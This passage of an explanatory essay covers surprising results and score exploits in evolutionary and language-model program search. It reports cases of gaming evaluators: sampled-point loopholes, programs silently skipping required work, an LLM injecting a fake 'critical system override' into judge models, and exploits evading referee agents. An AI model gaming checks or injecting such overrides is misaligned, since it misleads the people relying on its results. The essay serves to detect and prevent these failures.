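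The elbow walk came from the simulation. The real robot estimated its speed with a camera mounted on top, which gave wild readings when the robot flipped over, so the team set any distance below zero or above 2 metres in a five-second trial to zero. This was a sensible way to handle falls, but an upside-down walk that worked would probably have scored zero too. A filter meant to remove false successes can therefore also remove a real one.

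Sumeet Batra and colleagues later had a similar surprise with a simulated two-legged humanoid. Dharna and colleagues explain that this standard test usually ends a trial as soon as the robot's torso drops below a set height. The rule saves computing time and makes learning easier, because a fallen robot rarely does anything useful. Batra's team removed it to see what other movements a search for varied walks would find. They had thought zero foot contact was unreachable, but the humanoid fell over at once and pushed itself along with its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost never touching the ground.

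Whether this movement is a success again depends on the purpose. It fails as a way for a robot to carry a tray, but it is a valid entry in a catalogue of possible movements if the simulated friction is realistic, which someone could check by varying the friction. Either way, everyone who used the standard test had missed the movement because of the height rule.

### A quantum state beyond the limit

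Users of Mario Krenn's program Melvin also have to judge strange winners, although Melvin isn't strictly an evolutionary search. It designs experiments with entangled photons, which are particles of light whose properties are linked so that a measurement of one is related to measurements of the others. Melvin assembles optical parts at random, calculates the result and adds useful arrangements to its set of parts.

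Krenn, Malik and colleagues (2015), in *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments*, report that Melvin found 51 experiments in about 150 hours on a laptop, many of them odd-looking. In 50 of the experiments, one of the four light paths from the crystals never mixed with any other, which made the layout lopsided. The researchers worked out that this removes unwanted events in which both pairs of photons come from the same crystal. Melvin also sometimes used a beam splitter just to throw away half the light, because its set of parts didn't include an ordinary filter.

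Krenn told Dharna and colleagues about a result that had seemed impossible. The program had two crystals, each of which could produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions. Krenn compares the dimensions to colours, with both photons red, both green or both blue. Two such pairs have 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, so Krenn thought nine dimensions was the absolute limit, but a week later the program had found a state with ten.

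Krenn found the explanation after several days of discussion with the physicist Anton Zeilinger. The limit rested on the assumption that each crystal would produce one pair of photons. In Melvin's arrangement, all four photons came from either the first crystal or the second, and quantum mechanics allowed both possibilities to exist together. The crystal they came from became another property that could be entangled. Krenn hadn't known that the physicist Leonard Mandel had used a similar technique in the early 1990s.

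The limit seemed mathematically certain because it came from multiplying three by three. The multiplication was correct, but the assumption about where the photons came from was wrong. When a winner exceeds a theoretical limit, it helps to write out the derivation and check whether the winner satisfies every assumption in it.

Understanding the mechanism also gave the researchers better evidence than another calculation could have. They could apply the idea to new cases by hand, and several groups have since observed effects predicted by the theory that grew out of it. An exploit rarely has an explanation that leads to correct predictions elsewhere. Other designs from the program have also worked in practice, and *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Quantum Technologies* (2022) credits the program's blueprints with enabling laboratories to observe many new quantum phenomena.

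### Laws, requirements and habits

People may object to a surprising winner because it breaks a law of nature, fails an engineering requirement or conflicts with how they usually think, but only breaking a law of nature makes the solution impossible.

| Result | Objection | Basis | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| All carbon atoms at one point | Atoms can't occupy the same place | Law | Reject it and correct the model |
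| Lens system 23 metres long | Nobody could use it | Requirement | Reject it for this job and add a limit |
| Slow rock between two very fast layers | Rock doesn't normally look like this | Expectation | Test it against evidence the score left out |
| Robot that walks on its elbows | Robots walk on their feet | Habit | Check the simulator, then try it |
| Ten-dimensional quantum state | The limit is nine | Habit, mistaken for a law | Check the assumptions behind the limit |

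Requirements depend on the job, and the person who set them can change them. The 23-metre lens breaks no law of optics. The fusion controller kept the plasma stable in the real machine, which physicists had doubted a neural network could do, but it violated a genuine requirement by straining the reactor.

Habits are harder to deal with because they are often correct. The geophysicists who dismissed the seismic maps were relying on experience of real rock, and they were right. An objection based on habit is a good reason to run another check, but it shouldn't end the investigation. Saving a rejected winner with a note of the objection takes little effort, and it lets someone return to the result if the objection turns out to be weak.

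Peter Bentley's evolutionary system designed tables, though professional designers told him in the 1990s that a computer couldn't invent even one. The system scored designs on practical requirements, such as having a flat top, staying upright under a load and being light enough to carry. Lehman and colleagues report that one of the tables was built and used for nearly two decades.

The evolved antenna on NASA's ST5 spacecraft had to meet much stricter requirements. It had to send and receive signals in the right directions, fit in the space available and survive the launch, and engineers could test all of this on a prototype. The laws of electromagnetism don't require an antenna to be symmetrical or tidy. NASA flew the design, whose odd shape was the only thing against it.

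## Evolutionary search with language models

Engineers could judge the ST5 antenna by looking at it and testing a prototype. Computer programs are harder to judge this way because a single run can produce thousands of them, some hundreds of lines long, and an exploit may consist of five missing characters.

### How a language model breeds programs

GenProg changed programs without using any information about what the code was for. In newer systems such as AlphaEvolve, a language model writes the changes. The user supplies a few simple starting programs, some advice in plain English and an evaluator. In each round, the system shows the model some of the higher-scoring programs, and the model writes altered versions of them. The evaluator runs and scores each new program. Selection works as it did for the bookshelf, but mutation is very different because a language model's edits usually run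 and often contain an idea about the problem, whereas random edits usually break the program.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer to most of them and improved on several. One of the problems it improved on was to choose as many points as possible on a 64 by 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. The record was 110, and the researchers who set it had spent months looking for 112. AlphaEvolve found 112 in a few days, with some advice about the likely shape of the answer.

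Calls to a language model are slow and expensive, so the team mostly evolved programs that search for an answer instead of programs that state one. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far, and its score is the best answer it finds. One call to the model can therefore lead to millions of fast trials. With so many trials, the search is also much more likely to find and exploit flaws in the scoring formula. If 1,000 programs try a million answers each, a flaw that shows up once in a hundred million trials will show up about ten times.

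*MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) evolves algorithms for cosmology, for example to reconstruct how matter was distributed in the early universe. A new algorithm often contains numbers whose best values are unknown, such as the scale at which to smooth a map, and a good idea with a bad number would score poorly. MadEvolve therefore tunes these numbers before it scores the program. This makes the comparison between ideas fairer, but it also gives every program more chances to fit quirks of the few simulations used for scoring. Li and colleagues try to keep the number of adjustable values small for this reason, and they test the finished algorithms on simulations with a different resolution.

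### Rules checked only at sample points

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of solving the problem. Some loopholes arose when a rule had to hold everywhere, such as "this function is never negative", but the evaluator tested it only at separate points. The researchers call such an evaluator leaky.

Suppose a function must not go below zero anywhere between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 101 evenly spaced points: 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. A candidate proposes

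f(x) = −sin²(100πx)

At each of the 101 tested points, 100πx is a whole multiple of π, so the sine is zero and the function passes. Everywhere else the function is negative, and it reaches −1 halfway between neighboring tested points. If the score rewards a low average, this function gets −0.5, and no function that obeys the rule can get below 0.

(On a real computer the sine comes out very slightly wrong, and f might be −10⁻²⁷ at a tested point. A strict test would reject that by luck. Most evaluators allow for rounding errors much larger than this, so the function would pass.)

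Adding more evenly spaced points doesn't solve the problem. A test at 1,001 such points catches this function, because f(0.005) = −1, but −sin²(1000πx) passes. Random points would catch both, since both functions are negative almost everywhere. Random points are much worse at finding a narrow dip. If a function is negative on only one ten-thousandth of the interval, 1,000 random points miss the dip about 90% of the time.

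The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues attempted had a similar loophole. The task was to find a function that overlaps strongly with shifted copies of itself, relative to the square of its total area. The best known example scored 0.37, and a proof showed that no function could score above 0.411. The language model could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the areas numerically. Every run eventually produced a highly irregular function that the evaluator measured inaccurately and gave an impossible score. A small error is enough to exceed the limit. If the evaluator measures the overlap correctly but misses a tenth of the function's area, the score rises by 23%, from 0.37 to about 0.46, because the area is squared.

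This exploit was detectable because its score violated the proved limit. A milder exploit that scored 0.40 would have looked like a discovery. If the team tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, whose areas a program can add up.

Scoring a program on selected test cases can miss failures on other inputs. For a tiling puzzle from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the team asked for a program that worked on a square grid of any size, but scored it only on grids whose side length was a perfect square, such as 36. One evolved program was optimal for all perfect-square side lengths but unreliable for others, which did not affect its score.

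### Closing the gaps

One remedy is a limit on how steep the function can be. If its slope never exceeds L and the tested points are a distance h apart, then no point is more than h/2 from a tested one, and so

f(x) ≥ (lowest tested value) − L × h/2

The evaluator can then require every tested value to be at least L × h/2, instead of at least 0. For −sin²(100πx), the steepest slope is 100π, or about 314, and h is 0.01, so every tested value would have to be at least 1.57. They are all 0, so the function fails. A sound function with the same steepest slope that never drops below 0.1 would pass only if the evaluator tested about 1,600 points.

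The slope limit has to come from the formula or from a restriction on what candidates may propose. If the evaluator estimated the slope from the tested values, which are all equal, the estimate would be zero and the function would pass.

Georgiev and colleagues used a slope limit to repair a problem about graphs, which are sets of points with some pairs joined by lines. They wanted the smallest share of triangles (triples of points with all three pairs joined) for a given share of joined pairs. Each program supplied 100 graphs, each plotted as one point on a chart of triangles against joined pairs. The evaluator connected the chart points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath.

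The area soon fell below the true value, which mathematicians already knew. The true curve bulges upwards between certain points, so a straight line between them cuts off the bulge. A graph with half of all pairs joined can avoid triangles completely, but with two thirds joined, at least 22.2% of triples must be triangles. A straight line between those two points gives 11.1% in the middle, but the true minimum there is 11.9%. All the graphs were real, but the programs had placed them so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

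The team knew that the true curve never falls as the share of joined pairs rises, and that its slope is never more than 3. The new evaluator therefore drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right, and used the lowest line at each position. With only the two graphs above, this gives 22.2% in the middle. That estimate is much too high, but the method can never give one that is too low, so a program could improve its score only by supplying a real graph that lowered the estimate. The search then converged on the correct curve.

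Exact arithmetic is the other remedy, though not by itself. An exact calculation of −sin²(100πx) at the 101 points gives exactly zero, and the function still passes. Exact arithmetic helps because it makes a different kind of test reliable, one that covers the whole interval at once. Take the polynomial

p(x) = x² − 1.01x + 0.255015

The quadratic is positive at all 101 points, and its lowest tested value is 0.000015. The school formula for quadratics can show whether it crosses zero without any sampling. Here b² − 4ac is 1.0201 − 1.02006 = 0.00004, which is positive, so the curve crosses zero twice and is negative between about 0.502 and 0.508. Similar methods count the crossings of longer polynomials, but the answer can depend on a tiny difference between large numbers, and ordinary computer arithmetic may round that difference to the wrong sign. Calculating with exact fractions avoids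 this.

In one of the problems in Georgiev and colleagues, the score depends on the last place where a function changes sign, and an earlier sign change scores better. Their best functions last change sign near 2, on the scale the polynomials use, and then touch zero at several later places without crossing. In one solution, the last touch is at 141. If the curve dipped below zero there by an amount too small for the computer to detect, the true score would be 70 times worse than the reported one. The team tried a fast evaluator that used floating-point arithmetic, which let invalid solutions through, and a slower, more reliable one that used fractions.

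When an evaluator can't compute an exact score, it can be designed to underestimate rather than overestimate. The team looked for the largest solid object that can be moved round two bends in a corridor. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of steps, so they divided the object into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. They estimate the volume of their best shape at 1.84 and can guarantee at least 1.81. Even the guaranteed volume is larger than that of the better of the two earlier candidates, which is about 1.77.

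A few results were verified more rigorously. For one family of constructions, other AI systems derived a general proof from the evolved program and then translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A proof that covers all cases leaves no untested ones for a search to exploit. This worked only where the proof was fairly elementary.

### Programs that skip the work

Some leaks involve no subtle mathematics. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved programs to save memory in language models. A model stores information about every token (a word or part of one) in its prompt, and for a long prompt this can take up as much memory as the model itself. The programs selected which entries to delete, and were scored by the model's accuracy on a set of long-text tasks after the deletion.

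In a test that required deleting 88% of the tokens in the model's memory, programs from two of the runs scored 95.6, while the model with its memory intact scored 95.7. The researchers thought these scores were suspiciously close, so they checked which tokens the programs had kept and found that neither had deleted any. The original code sorted the tokens so that the most important came last, then cut the list down to that last part. In both programs, the language model's edits had removed the five characters of code that made the cut, and the evaluator never checked the length of the list.

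With the cut restored, the two programs behind the false records scored a mediocre 68.2 and a very bad 27.0, compared with 84.6 for the project's best policy. A program that deletes nothing is the counterpart of the motionless pole for Sims's creatures, and scoring one before the run would have exposed the leak. The evaluator now checks how many entries a program keeps and treats a violation as an invalid result rather than a low score.

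A longer run in the same project went wrong in the same way. At iteration 1,073 its best program scored about 90.7, using the same three signals as the project's best policy. At iteration 1,264 a new program took the lead with about 95.6, but it too had lost the cut, which this time was in a part of the file that comments marked as outside the editable region. The software still applied edits anywhere in the file, and the standard prompt didn't tell the language model that any part was off limits. The search had replaced the earlier program with the later one and discarded it. Poudel and colleagues rejected the later program and reported the earlier one, but cautioned that a single run can't show whether finding it was luck.

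In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three versions of evolutionary search on several tasks, 40 times each, with 200 iterations per run. One task was to put 100 database transactions in an order that finishes them quickly. The evaluator checked that the order was consistent, but not that it contained all 100 transactions. A method called AdaEvolve produced a program that ran only one transaction and scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result.

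Only 2 of AdaEvolve's 40 runs exploited the evaluator. Papers in this field usually report one run, and sometimes two or three. Three runs picked at random from the 40 would include at least one of the exploits only about 15% of the time, so researchers doing that few runs would usually have concluded that the evaluator was sound.

The exploit also distorted the comparison between methods. AdaEvolve had the highest expected score for a single run, 4,766, compared with 4,255 and 4,229 for the other two methods. If the two runs that found the exploit each scored about 21,000, AdaEvolve's other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, which would put it last.

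A second exploit in the same experiment is more worrying because its gain was modest. The best program from another method, OpenEvolve, dropped about 45 of the 100 transactions in one of three test workloads and completed the other two. It scored 4,973, while the best program that did all the work scored 4,386. This 13% improvement would not cause alarm, because a good new scheduling idea might achieve about the same.

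### When the evaluator includes a language model

Counting the scheduled transactions would have caught both exploits. Some evaluators can't be reduced to a count, because a language model does part of the judging.

Georgiev and colleagues tried this with a guessing game. The evolved program had to identify a hidden mathematical function, and could pay to ask simple questions of an "oracle", a cheap language model that knew the function and had been told not to reveal it. At first the programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later programs found phrasings that led the oracle to repeat the function in its reply, and the search then mainly improved how quickly a program could do this. The team stopped the leak by restricting the oracle to "yes" and "no", although its answers were still often wrong.

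Their other experiment was a logic puzzle. Three guards stand in front of three doors that hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third is truthful only about the first door. The player may ask two questions and then opens a door. Within minutes the search found a strategy that wins $110 every time if the guards follow their rules. However, cheap language models played the guards and made mistakes on questions of the form "if I asked you this, would you say yes?", so the strategy earned $83 on average.

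The language model writing the programs identified the problem in its notes and first tried clearer wording, which raised the average to $94. It then proposed a prompt injection, a message designed to override another model's instructions, and wrote that "we attack the framework of the simulation itself". The program earned $103 with a question that announced a system error, and the full $110 with one that announced a "critical system override" and ordered the guard to tell the truth. The final program would not work against guards who understood the puzzle.

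### A second agent as referee

These experiments bear on a popular defence, which is to have another language model look for cheating. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* presents Vesper, a system that uses this defence. A coding agent writes each candidate program, and can read files, run tests and fix its errors before submitting it. After the evaluator scores the program, a separate agent reads the code and decides whether it addresses the problem or exploits the scoring. Flagged programs can't become parents, however high their scores.

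The check matters more for Vesper than for older systems, because an agent with file access may be able to read or change the evaluator. In tests on packing 26 circles into a square, more capable models produced exploits at higher rates, which surprised the researchers.

Even a good referee can let exploits through. Suppose it catches each exploit with 95% probability, independently of the others. After 14 exploits, the chance that it has accepted at least one is about 50%, and after 45 it is 90%. The descendants of an accepted exploit will resemble it, so the referee will probably miss many of those too. In effect, the search selects for programs that score well on the evaluator and also get past the referee.

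A referee reads the candidate's code, including any comments, which can contain arguments or instructions. Removing comments before the review is an easy precaution, but names and text inside the program can contain them too.

A designer can test a referee on programs whose status is already known. Good test cases would include the two programs that kept every token, the scheduler that skipped 45 transactions, and some unusual programs that are sound. If the referee detects few exploits in an ordinary run, there may have been few to find, or it may have missed them. The referee is useful for faults that nobody has thought of yet, but an exact check is better for known ones. For example, a test of the list's length catches every program that keeps too many tokens, and comments in the code can't affect the result.

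### Is this the same failure as reward hacking?

When a reinforcement-learning agent games its reward, the training changes the agent itself, which may then behave similarly in other tasks. In a system like AlphaEvolve, the score only determines which programs are kept. The language model that wrote them doesn't change, so deleting the programs removes the exploit. Some researchers have also trained the model on the results between rounds, in which case gaming the score can affect both the programs and the model.

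There is a good case that this difference is superficial and that all of these are one failure. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming by behaviour, without mentioning intent, and Goodhart's law applies to anything that selects by score. A language model wrote the scheduler that ran one transaction, and blind edits produced GenProg's sorting program that returned an empty list, yet the two are very similar. The missing cut in the memory programs might have been a mistake, since the model that made the edits was fairly small and, during the longer run, had its reasoning switched off. Selection would have promoted the program whether or not the model meant to cheat, and the same check on the output would have stopped it.

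One reason to treat language-model search differently from blind search is that it can reach exploits that blind search would probably miss. A blind search finds an exploit with 20 parts only if the parts raise the score along the way. A language model can write all 20 in one edit because it can predict their combined effect. In the guard puzzle, the model had already written the correct solution and described why it was failing before it set out to manipulate the judge. It wrote a fake system override, which random edits are unlikely to produce. The setup was partly responsible, since the guards were broken, honest wording had not fixed them, and the score counted only money.

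Unlike random mutation, a language model can also follow instructions. When Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve that one problem had a known smaller solution, it found much better constructions straight away. A clearly stated rule would therefore probably prevent some exploits. The memory-cache run doesn't test this, because nobody had told the model about the protected code.

The evidence on whether better models will help is mixed. Poudel and colleagues recommend reasoning models because they consider them more likely to respect unenforced rules, but they did not test this. Vesper's results suggest that stronger models exploit loopholes more, though these results come from one packing problem and from agents with unusually free access to files. Both could be right if stronger models are better at obeying the rules they are given and also better at finding loopholes those rules don't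 cover.

A designer can check part of this by stating the missing rule precisely in the model's instructions and running the search again. If the exploits stop, they probably occurred because the instructions hadn't forbidden the shortcut. The evaluator should still enforce the rule, because a model that breaks it in one edit out of a thousand has a 95% chance of breaking it at least once in 3,000 edits. If the violation raises the score, selection will keep it.
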